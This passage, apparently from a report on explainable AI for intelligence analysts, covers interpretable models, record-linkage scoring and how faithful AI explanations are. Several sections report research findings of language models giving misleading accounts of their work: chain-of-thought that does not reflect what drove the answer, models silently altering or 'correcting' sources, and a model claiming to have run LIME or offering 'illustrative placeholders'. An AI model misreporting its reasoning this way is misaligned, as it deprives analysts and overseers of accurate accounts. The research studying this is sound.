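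Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step more finely by restarting small models 50 times from every point in their solutions to mathematics problems and counting how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, a line about rechecking the problem's set-up did not change the chance of reaching that answer, while a similar line about rechecking a point's coordinates raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to identify the steps that mattered from the text alone, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. An analyst reading a model's reasoning about a missile brigade would face the same task, usually without reruns to check against.

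They also found that switching on a model's extended reasoning raised the share of responses in which the correct answer was already the more likely outcome from the first step, from 24% to 61%. Visible steps had more influence on hard problems than on easy ones, which suggests that written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it. Such cases may be becoming rarer, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

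Analysts can test some stated reasons. If a model ranks a report low "because it gives no date", the analyst can add a date and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of test on six small open models that had to choose among short profiles and name what a rejected one lacked. In one group of three models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with odds about 3.6 times as high. The result did not hold in a second group, or when the first group chose among six profiles instead of four. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was already in the profile, an error an analyst can catch by checking the text.

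### The case for listening to the model

The strongest evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained themselves. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different profile, with and without the explanation. If *a* is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *b* their accuracy with it,

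gain = (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The result weighs against the doubts about introspection in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

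Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In a dilemma where a car had to hit either four men or four women, GPT-5.2 let it hit the men, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model intervened, so the car hit the men again. The first answer alone would not have shown that the stated reason was unreliable. An analyst could run a similar test by changing one detail of a report, such as the nationality of the troops, and checking whether the assessment still follows the stated reason.

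These tasks are much simpler than assessing a foreign government's intentions, and an explanation can predict behaviour without describing its cause. Still, the results support using stated reasons as hypotheses to test. Another option is to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) presents a detector that does this and outperformed earlier methods on two benchmarks, but the paper describes the detector's output as diagnostic, not as the truth about the model. The detector also requires access to the model's internals, which an agency may not have for a model it rents.

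### What a checked quotation verifies

Quotations are the easiest part of a model's explanation to check. If a tool gives exact wording with citations, as McMahon proposes, ordinary software can confirm that the words appear in the source. This check verifies the evidence but not the model's reasoning. The sentence about the trucks may be genuine even if the model's conclusion that the brigade was moving came from a hint in the analyst's request.

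An accurate quotation also doesn't show what the model left out or altered elsewhere. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to represent sources faithfully but sometimes overrode them. In 65.1% of its reasoning texts, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then misrepresented it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to misrepresent the source without saying so. An analyst studying hostile propaganda needs to know what a broadcast said, including its false claims, but could receive a version with those claims removed or corrected, in which every remaining quotation is accurate.

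The analyst can still use a verified quotation in their own argument, after reading the passage in context and searching for reports that contradict it. To find out whether the quotation influenced the model, the agency has to delete it from the input and run the model again, several times if the answers vary. If the model reaches the same conclusion without the sentence about the trucks, the sentence was not necessary to that conclusion, though it may still be good evidence that the brigade is moving.

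## Comparisons of readable models with black boxes explained afterwards

Heat maps, rationales and stated reasons are all attempts to explain a black box that an agency has already accepted. The agency can instead look for an interpretable model. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people who make high-stakes decisions should do this before they accept a black box.

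### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, treats a post-hoc explanation as a simpler model that imitates the black box. Her case has five steps:

1. If the imitation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box, and nobody would need the original.
2. An explanation that falls short of this is wrong about the black box on some inputs.
3. Users cannot tell which inputs those are, so they cannot fully trust the explanation or the black box.
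4. An interpretable model avoids the problem because its explanation is the calculation it performs, and it is often just as accurate.
5. For high-stakes decisions, people should therefore accept a black box only after a serious attempt to build an interpretable model.

A stand-in that agreed with the launcher detector on 90% of its 1,090 alarms would be wrong about 109 of them, and nothing would show which ones. A stand-in can also agree closely with a model while relying on different factors. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, the journalists' model could use race to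 predict the scores well even though COMPAS did not use it.

The argument is weaker against explanations that are not stand-ins for the model. If an engineer edits the pad out of an image, reruns the detector and sees the score fall below the threshold, that result is true of the detector, even if it leaves much unexplained.

Step 4 needs evidence, and Rudin offers a reason to expect it. When data are limited, many models usually fit about equally well. The larger this set of models, which she calls a Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include an interpretable one, although finding it may take a lot of computation. She also suggests two rules. One would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. An agency could easily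 write this weaker rule into its contracts.

### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a short series of if-then statements. One that Rudin describes predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The software that found it searches for the list that minimises

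share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

A scoring system adds up small whole numbers. Another of Rudin's examples estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests gets one point for age and one for the arrests, for a score of 2 and a risk of 73%. If one arrest turns out to be a clerical error, the score drops to 1 and the risk to 50%. The prisoner's lawyer can work this out on paper, which makes the score much easier to contest than a black box's output.

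Additive models replace the points with curves:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Each curve *f* shows how one feature raises or lowers the score, whatever the values of the other features. Match scores that add up evidence from names, birth dates and other fields have this form. However, some curves are hard to understand even when plotted. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that widely used additive models with added pairs of features often learn shapes too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike restricted each pair to a simple hill-like shape and matched the accuracy of standard additive models on six tabular benchmarks.

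### Prototypes and named concepts

Rules and curves need meaningful inputs, such as age or vehicle length, but a single pixel means almost nothing. Heat maps show which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not how the network uses them. In an example from Rudin, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially identical.

Prototype networks add a comparison. During training, the network stores small parts of training images as prototypes, for example a raised launch tube. Given a new tile, it finds the place that most resembles each prototype and adds up the results:

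score = Σ *wⱼ* × (highest similarity between prototype *j* and any part of the tile)

The analyst sees the stored tube next to the matching part of the new image. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) explains that an ordinary neural network first turns the image into lists of numbers, which the model then compares with the prototypes. The analyst can therefore follow the addition but not how the model measures similarity.

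Concept bottleneck models use words instead. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict concepts that people had named and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. Suppose a launcher model scores three concepts from 0 to 1 and combines them as follows:

total = −4 + 2 × (tracked vehicle) + 4 × (launch rail) + 1 × (concrete pad)

launcher score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

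An analyst looks at the tile and sees that the supposed launch rail is the lowered boom of a tracked crane. The analyst sets that concept to 0, and the model recalculates:

| | Model's version | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked vehicle | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Launch rail | 0.8 | 0 |
| Concrete pad | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Launcher score | 0.88 | 0.23 |

The correction changes this output but not the model, which may misclassify the next crane as a launcher too. An agency would also need to record such corrections, because an analyst who expects a launcher could adjust the concepts until the score matches that expectation.

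In one of Koh and colleagues' tests, models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. Correcting two of these concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels, which made the test easier than real use. Koh and colleagues note a similar limitation in their bird experiments, where the simulated expert never misidentified a feature.

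### How much accuracy interpretable models give up

On tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a meaningful variable, the performance gap between readable models and black boxes is often small. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable neural network matched XGBoost, a strong black box made of many decision trees, on two datasets and performed slightly worse on three. Results for additive models are mixed. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) finds that neural versions often perform worse than XGBoost, while *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive, particularly on small datasets. Agencies often have few confirmed cases, which is a reason to try additive models.

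*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from Rudin's. Its best black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, against 90.0% for an additive model. A predictor that the researchers built from the black box's explanations lost little accuracy, and they conclude that an accurate black box with explanations gives up little of what an interpretable model would have shown. This is good evidence about overall trends, but it does not address Rudin's objection that users cannot tell which individual explanations are wrong. Rudin also warns that a black box with an explainer means two models to debug. The researchers had this problem during development, when reading the wrong entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation until they noticed.

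Small gaps in accuracy can matter when an agency is searching for something rare. If an interpretable launcher detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of empty tiles instead of 0.1%, its accuracy would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, but it would raise about 2,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and its precision would drop from 8% to 4%.

Results on images are less consistent. Koh and colleagues' concept models graded X-rays slightly better than a standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441. On 200 species of bird, their best concept model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the standard network 17.5%. When the researchers changed the backgrounds that had appeared with each species in training, the concept models did better, with errors of about 48% for the best of them and 63% for the standard network. An agency worried that a detector has learned to rely on the background, such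 as the gravel at one base, might accept slightly lower accuracy on familiar images in exchange for this robustness.

The radar model built on scattering centres in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* loses no accuracy on military targets. With only ten training images for each MSTAR vehicle type, it scored 92.3%, compared with 88.2% for the best earlier method listed. But the backgrounds in MSTAR images can reveal the vehicle type, so a high score there is weak evidence that the model recognises vehicles by their physical parts. On six types of ship, it scored 85.1%, compared with 56.7% for the best rival, but it recognised none of the general cargo ships.

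Satellite photographs provide a more direct comparison. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, collected 800 images of refineries, nuclear plants and other industrial sites in India, China and the United States. Their system uses a large model that accepts images to check whether particular features are visible, such as a thin flare stack, and averages the results for each type of site. Breaking the judgment into named parts made it more accurate. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the large model, the system scored 95.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 90.1 when the researchers gave Gemini only the names of the site types.

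### When prototypes and concepts mislead

People can see a model's parts and still misunderstand what they mean. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on prototype models. A match does not show whether the network responded to colour, shape or texture, and some prototypes capture background. One model gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of image parts that may look quite different to a person. An analyst shown a stored launch tube paired with a drainpipe would notice the error, but if the network had matched the shadow beside a real tube, the pairing would look correct.

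Named concepts carry a similar risk, because a label such as "launch rail" describes what the designers wanted the network to detect, which may not be what it detects. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. Koh and colleagues saw a symptom of this in a model they had trained to prioritize the final answer far above the concepts. Its answers became slightly less accurate when it was given the true concepts.

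Concept scores can also carry information that their names do not mention, which researchers call leakage. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, found a satellite-image model in which "streetlights and road signs" made "Sea & Lake" more likely. Their own method reduces one kind of leakage but not all of it. The team, most of whom work at the defence company Thales, applied it to an existing detector of vehicles, aircraft and boats. Using about ten concepts per class, the method agreed with the detector's labels 93% of the time, which measures imitation rather than accuracy. The detector still drew the boxes, and nothing explained where it put them. In one example, a car counted as a vehicle mainly because of the road around it and a "white blurry shape on darker background", an explanation that may be faithful but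 would not reassure an analyst.

Labelling concepts also takes experts' time. If an imagery analyst needs ten seconds to judge each of ten concepts on 2,000 tiles, the job takes about 56 hours. Training on fewer images may save some of that time, since Koh and colleagues' X-ray model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. Mondal and colleagues avoid the labelling by having a large model score the concepts, but then the score for "flare stack" comes from a black box. They tested whether the scores depend on the evidence by erasing parts of sites from 90 images. After three erasures, the score for the correct type fell by 0.43 on average, compared with 0.36 when the large model had only the type's name. The concept scores therefore did depend on the image, but not much more than the black box's direct answer did.

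Although concept models are readable, those trained the usual way did badly in new places. On the same industrial sites, one scored about 84 when its training included examples from every country, but 68 when tested on a country left out of its training.

### Language models and their internals

No interpretable model can draft an assessment or answer questions about a thousand reports as well as a large language model, so even Rudin's stricter rule would allow a black box for drafting. Only two of the 53 papers in Elhadri and colleagues' survey apply prototypes to text alone. For a narrow job such as sorting intercepts by topic, an agency can still compare a word-based scoring system with a black box.

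Researchers therefore try to interpret large models by examining their internal activity. One tool is a probe, a small model trained to detect a concept in that activity. Koh and colleagues found that probes on a standard image network misidentified about 9% of bird attributes, compared with 3% for the concept models. They also point out that a successful probe shows only that a network holds some information, not that the information affected its answer.

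Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts in advance. They rewrite the network's internal activity *h*, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *aₖdₖ*, with most *aₖ* equal to zero

Here *dₖ* is a pattern and *aₖ* is its strength. Researchers name a pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most, then suppress it and see whether the output changes. *XNNTab* builds the same technique into a small network for tabular data, where there are far fewer patterns to name.

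Suppose researchers find a pattern in a language model that is active in texts about military exercises. When they suppress it, the model's assessment of the missile brigade changes from "exercise" to "deployment". This would be good evidence that the pattern influenced the assessment. But the researchers might have mislabelled the pattern, and the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder failed to reproduce might also matter. The test also would not show whether the pattern was responding to the source reports or to a remark in the analyst's request. An analyst could reasonably treat the finding as a reason to recheck the request and the sources, but could not cite it in a report as evidence that the brigade is on exercise.

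### What benchmark comparisons leave out

Most comparisons train both models once on a fixed dataset, which can understate the value of the interpretable model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved performance far more than changing the algorithm did.

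Benchmarks also tend to include plenty of examples of every target, which agencies rarely have. Shaya trained radar networks on images of civilian vehicles taken at some downward angles and tested them at others. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. When the network was also trained on images of other vehicles at the new angle, its accuracy on a vehicle without such images fell from 22.4% to 9.0% at the 45-degree gap, mostly because it mistook that vehicle for the better-documented types. An agency with thousands of images of ordinary lorries and a handful of a foreign launcher could easily have the same problem, and a comparison on a balanced benchmark would not show which kind of model would be more accurate in that situation.

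A score for the model alone also doesn't measure how well analysts make decisions with it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews experiments in which explanations and interpretable models often changed people's decisions very little, partly because many participants did not engage with them. Miller proposes that tools stop recommending an answer and instead show the evidence for and against each possibility the user is considering. A concept model could do this for a launcher, a crane and a decoy side by side, listing the missing launch rail as evidence against a launcher. Miller presents this as a research framework, and its effect on analysts' errors still has to be measured.

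## Tests of explanations for identity matches and network links

A false identity match causes further errors, whereas a false detection concerns one image or message, which the analyst who checks it can discard. If software wrongly matches a traveller named Karim Haddad to a suspect of the same name and merges their records, the suspect's file will include every flight the traveller takes and every call he makes, and the relatives he phones will appear as the suspect's contacts. Analysts who later open the file will see no sign that it combines two people's records.

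People make the same mistake without software. DW reports that Macedonian officers arrested Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, in 2003 only because he shared a name with an al-Qaeda suspect. The CIA then flew him to a secret prison in Kabul. The CIA Inspector General opened an investigation after hearing that officers had wrongly believed him to be a terrorist travelling on a false German passport. Garden Court Chambers' *Greg Ó Ceallaigh KC and Alex Schymyck successfully represent innocent man* (2025) describes a man whom Britain's Home Office kept out of the country for nearly seven months after confusing his file with that of a deportee who had a similar name, birth date and nationality. Officials first accepted that they had probably mixed up the files, then decided that he was the deportee under another identity. In both cases, officials took evidence that the man was someone else as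 a sign that he was using a false identity.

### A score that adds up field by field

Miller's proposal to show people the evidence for and against each possibility has an old counterpart in record matching. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free matching software from Britain's Ministry of Justice, sets out a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, *m* is the chance that two records agree if they belong to the same person, and *u* is the chance that they agree if they do not. The field then adds a weight to the score:

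weight if the field agrees = log₂(*m*/*u*)

weight if it disagrees = log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*))

Suppose the two Haddad records agree on surname and birth year but give different cities. Before comparing any fields, the agency puts the odds that two such records match at 1 in 100,000.

| Evidence | *m* | *u* | Multiplies the odds by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 |
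| Birth year agrees | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | +5.6 |
| City disagrees | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3/0.9, or one third | −1.6 |
| All three fields | | | 1,425 | +10.5 |
| Prior odds | | | 1/100,000 | −16.6 |
| Total | | | 0.01425 | −6.1 |

Odds of 0.01425 correspond to a probability of 0.01425/1.01425, or about 1.4%. An analyst told only that the surname and birth year agree would probably guess a much higher probability, because that description leaves out the prior odds, the largest number in the table.

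The table is a faithful explanation because it is the calculation that produced the score. Splink can draw it for any pair of records as a waterfall chart with one bar per field. Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) reports that people have used the software on more than 100 million records. An analyst can challenge the value of any bar. For example, if Haddad is common where these records come from, so that 5% of unrelated pairs share it, the surname multiplies the odds by 18 instead of 90, and the probability falls to about 0.3%.

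The chart does not show whether two bars count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the factors is correct only if the fields are independent, both among true matches and among non-matches. Suppose the records also agree on birthplace (*m* 0.9, *u* 0.02) and nationality (*m* 0.95, *u* 0.05). Their factors of 45 and 19 would raise the probability from 1.4% to 92%. But people born in the same town nearly always share a nationality, so once birthplace agrees, nationality adds almost no evidence. Counting birthplace alone gives 39%. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) notes that statisticians commonly assume independence because they usually cannot estimate the full model, though simpler models can allow for some dependence.

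Aliases and false papers alter *m*. With the figures in the table, a disagreement on birth year divides the odds by about 20. If the agency assumes that its suspect gives a false birth year half the time, *m* falls to 0.5 and the same disagreement only halves the odds. The assumption may be right for a trained agent, but it weakens the evidence that could clear an unrelated person. An analyst can question the assumption only if the chart shows *m* and *u* as well as the weights.

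Fellegi and Sunter also proposed two thresholds. Software links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs that score below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that, for chosen rates of false links and missed links, this rule sends as few pairs as possible to reviewers. That guarantee depends on correct values of *m* and *u*. In the birthplace example, double counting could lift a pair that needed review above the upper threshold.

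### Explaining neural matchers

Neural matchers read two records as text and score them together. They cope better with misspellings and misplaced fields, but their scores do not break down into weights. They can also rely too much on shared words. *Learning from Natural Language Explanations for Generalizable Entity Matching* (2024) describes small edits that should have turned 300 matches into non-matches. Ordinary matchers changed their answer in only 71 of the 300 cases, while matchers trained on written explanations as well as labels did so in 164.

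*LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) explains why LIME and similar attribution methods work badly on pairs of records. The effect of deleting "Haddad" from one record depends on whether the other still contains it, but LIME's weighted sum treats the two words as separate. Non-matches are even harder to explain, because when a pair already scores close to zero, deleting words can hardly lower the score, and no word gets much weight. A traveller's lawyer would learn nothing about why the system decided that two records didn't match, or what might make them match.

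Barlaug's method, LEMON, explains one record at a time while holding the other fixed. It also estimates how much the match score would rise if words from one record appeared in the other, and it groups words when single words have too little effect. Barlaug compared methods by simulating users who tried to reverse a matcher's decision with as few changes as possible. The comparison used a score from 0 to 1 that combined how often an explanation suggested changes to reverse the decision and how often those changes worked. LIME averaged 0.76 for matches but 0.07 for non-matches, while integrated gradients averaged 0.69 and 0.02.

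Barlaug then gave the same task to 100 people with no experience of record matching, half with LIME's explanations and half with LEMON's. The success rate for matches was 54% with LIME and about 64% with LEMON, and for non-matches it was 15% with LIME and 49% with LEMON. LEMON's explanations were still rough. When Barlaug changed a few words and compared the matcher's new score with the score the explanation implied, the typical error was about half as large as the predicted change.

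The experiment measured whether people understood the matcher but didn't test whether they caught its mistakes. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested decisions directly, with 271 people matching documents. Explanations of a black-box model made them less accurate, while aids designed for the task helped. Matching documents differs from matching identities, but the result is a reason to test an identity tool with its users before assuming that explanations will improve their decisions.

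Large language models can match records and explain their decisions in the same answer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with post-hoc methods on three models and ten datasets. Each model scored the importance of every field and proposed changes that would reverse its decision. One of the post-hoc methods, CERTA, copies values from a third record into one of the pair until the decision flips, then repeats this with other records and counts which fields mattered.

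| Test of explanations by field | Models' own explanations | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy left as the "most important" fields disappear (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Share of proposed changes that reversed the decision | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.82 to 1 |

CERTA's changes always flipped the model's decision, because CERTA finds them by trying them on the model. When Teofili and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 how it had produced its importance scores, most of its answers described running LIME, but several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". With two of the three prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations were also much less faithful when its decision was wrong, which is when an analyst would most need them. By contrast, the quality of the post-hoc explanations hardly depended on whether the model was right.

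Teofili and colleagues reduced the computation needed for post-hoc explanations by up to a factor of ten, with little loss of quality, by using the model's own explanation to choose which fields to test first. An agency could reserve these explanations for matches that would lead to action against someone.

### People, aliases and scripts

These tests provide little evidence about suspects with several names. Barlaug tested mainly on product and citation records, and Teofili and colleagues mainly on product records. Teofili and colleagues' one dataset with personal names was an artificial stress test that mixed names, addresses and random sentences across 105 fields, and the attributions were less faithful on it. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 older benchmarks for record matching, which cover products, citations, music, restaurants, beer and companies,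 but not people.

Their own benchmark contains 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and other public sources. Many of the pairs describe people, and about 4% contain records in different scripts. In one pair, both records name a Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The older rule-based matcher scored the pair at 0.98, although the two men have different fathers and national identity numbers. A chart of that score would show strong agreement on name and country, but an analyst would need to see the conflicting fields with equal prominence.

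The best language model, GPT-4o, wrongly matched about 4% of the non-matching pairs. The rule-based matcher, which OpenSanctions had set to miss as few true matches as possible, wrongly matched about 62%. The language models made different errors, missing people whose names appeared in different scripts and treating small slips, such as a date wrong by one day, as proof of different identities. When the scripts differ, an analyst needs to see the name in its original script beside the version that the software compared.

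Under the standard prompt in these tests, the models were to declare a match unless they found a contradiction. That suits a benchmark in which 77% of pairs match, partly because earlier software had removed the obvious non-matches. It would be dangerous in a search where the prior odds are 1 in 100,000. The median record had only five completed fields, and nearly empty records rarely reveal a contradiction even when they don't match. Smith and colleagues scored the models' decisions but not their stated reasons, so how well explanations work on such records remains untested.

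### Chains of merges

Suppose record A is Karim Haddad, born in 1984 in Beirut, record B contains only the name Karim Haddad, and record C is Karim Haddad, born in 1971 in Hamburg. A matches B, and B matches C, so software that treats matching as transitive groups all three without comparing A with C. An analyst who asks why A matches B, or why B matches C, will get a reasonable explanation, but neither explanation will show that A and C have different birth years and birthplaces.

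Linking errors compound quickly. One false link between a group of 10 records and a group of 12 implies 120 false pairs. If each link in a ten-link chain independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chain has about a 60% chance of containing no error.

Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, measured the effect of accepting every chain of matches on six datasets. On one with five million records, it cut a score that combines precision and recall from 0.667 to 0.002. On a set of citations, it raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885 because it joined records that the matcher had failed to connect directly. They suggest that chains are safe when the matcher's precision is above 0.9, but on one of their datasets, a set of place names, accepting every chain cut the combined score from 0.889 to 0.771 even though precision had been 0.994 before chaining.

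Their remedy compares up to three typical records from each group before joining the groups, and blocks the merge if any comparison fails. This preserved the score of 0.667 on the large dataset and raised the score for place names to 0.972. They also require stronger evidence for sparse records and use firm rules to reject matches, such as "different phone number means different restaurant". An intelligence agency could not apply that rule to people who change phones to avoid surveillance, but it could send such conflicts to an analyst.

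De Meer Pardo and Braschler (2025), in *TransClean*, also test the implied pairs. If the matcher rejects the match between A and C, something in the chain is probably wrong, and a person can inspect a few of its links. The method raised the combined score by an average of 24 points out of 100 when the data came from several sources. It would miss errors that the matcher makes consistently. For example, a matcher that ignores birth years will also accept that match when it compares A and C directly.

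Logic-based systems can show the whole chain of reasoning behind a match. *ASPEN* (Xiang, Bienvenu and colleagues, 2024) explains each merge with a proof tree, which starts from facts in the database and shows every rule and earlier merge that led to the conclusion. The system also separates certain merges, which appear in every largest set of merges that the rules allow, from possible merges, which appear in at least one. Even a certain merge may be wrong, because the rules may be wrong. In the Haddad case, a rule that nobody has two birth years would make A–B and B–C each possible but forbid both together, so the analyst would see a choice between them instead of a finished identity.

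Sometimes even the choice between A and C is too coarse. *Combining Global and Local Merges in Logic-based Entity Resolution* (Bienvenu, Cima and colleagues, 2023) points out that some entries for "J. Smith" may refer to Joe Smith and others to Jane Smith. Software should therefore be able to assign each appearance of a name separately.

### Predicted links

Once an agency has settled who is who, it can store people, phones, addresses and organisations as a knowledge graph, a network in which each link states a fact, such as "Haddad called Nasser". A model can then predict links that are missing from the data, such as an unrecorded association between two people. Many of these models represent each item and relation as a list of numbers. In TransE, one of the simplest, a proposed link scores well if

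*h* + *r* ≈ *t*

where *h* stands for the first person, *r* for the relation and *t* for the second person. The numbers give an analyst no idea which recorded facts led to the prediction.

Some methods, such as Kelpie, look for the recorded facts that the prediction depends on most. Others select a connected part of the graph or a path between the two people. *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) argues that paths are easier to interpret than individual facts or unrestricted pieces of the graph. A path explaining an association between Haddad and a suspect might run from Haddad to a phone, then to Nasser, and then to the suspect.

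Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness by deleting the facts it cites, retraining the model and checking how far the predicted link falls in the model's ranking. This tests whether the model relied on those facts, not whether the predicted association exists. If the link drops from first place to fourth, its reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.25. *eXpath* (2024) reports that deleting the facts its method selected lowered such measures by at least 15% more, on average, than deleting those selected by two older methods, including Kelpie.

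Other tests rely on people's opinions. In *KGExplainer* (2024), students and professors compared four methods' explanations of 20 predicted links, and chose the new method's in 65 of 78 answers. That result measures plausibility, not faithfulness. *LinkLogic* (2024) describes most earlier evaluation as subjective and introduces a benchmark built on family relations. These make good tests because the right reasons are known. For example, a man's wife's child is probably his child too. There is no such agreement about what a phone contact shared by two suspects means.

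An agency can count how often a kind of path has correctly indicated an association. *Interaction Embeddings for Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) measures an explanation's reliability by the number of similar structures elsewhere in the graph. Suppose 400 pairs of people are linked by the same kind of path, a shared phone contact that may be a taxi firm, and thorough checks have confirmed an association for 12 of the pairs. Such a path then indicates an association only 3% of the time, even if it faithfully shows what the model used.

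A wrong merge can also create a false path. If "Nasser" is really two men, one who knows Haddad and another who knows the suspect, every step in the explanation will appear in the database, but the connection will be false. Deleting either step would lower the prediction, so the explanation would pass the faithfulness test.

### What an analyst should be able to see and undo

For an identity match, the analyst should see the original records side by side, with the prior odds and the fields that disagree or are blank. For a merged identity, the display should also show the chain of comparisons that linked the records and identify any pairs that were never compared. It should label a predicted link to distinguish it from recorded facts, and show every merge on the link's path and the past accuracy of similar paths.

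Splitting a merged identity is harder than creating one. *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (2019) notes that a merged record can depend on the order in which software combined its sources, so an agency needs to keep the original records. One merge can also trigger others. About a third of the pairs in the OpenSanctions benchmark arose this way, for example when merging two records of a politician also merged the records of the office each held. Undoing the first merge should reverse those that followed and alert anyone who received a report based on them. OpenSanctions logs each analyst's judgment and lets analysts revisit it when new evidence arrives.

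Even rare errors can leave many records to repair. According to the Home Office's *Immigration* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, merged identities affected around 46,000 records in one immigration database, or about 0.02% of the total. Officials had resolved just over 13,000 of them.

The man whom Britain kept out had little information about the deportee, a problem also seen in lawsuits over watchlists. His lawyers eventually showed that he had been attending university and going to the gym while the deportee was in prison or immigration detention. A comparison of names and birth dates can't take such evidence into account, so an analyst must be able to add it and override the score. The system must then store the decision that they are two different men, or it may merge them again when it processes the next batch of records.

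## Tests of counterfactual explanations as warning indicators

ICD 203 requires analysts, where appropriate, to identify indicators that would alter their judgment or change the likelihood of an alternative. McMahon left these requirements out of his criteria for AI tools to keep the criteria simple. A counterfactual explanation might supply such an indicator because it identifies a change that would alter a model's output, but that change is not necessarily a good reason for an analyst to reconsider a judgment.

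### The smallest change that alters the output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant learns what mattered without learning how the model works. To find such a statement, software keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered case *x′*:

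minimise over *x′*, maximise over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the real case, *f* is the model and *y′* is the desired output. The first term penalises an altered case that misses the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the real case. In practice, the software raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

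*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MADₖ

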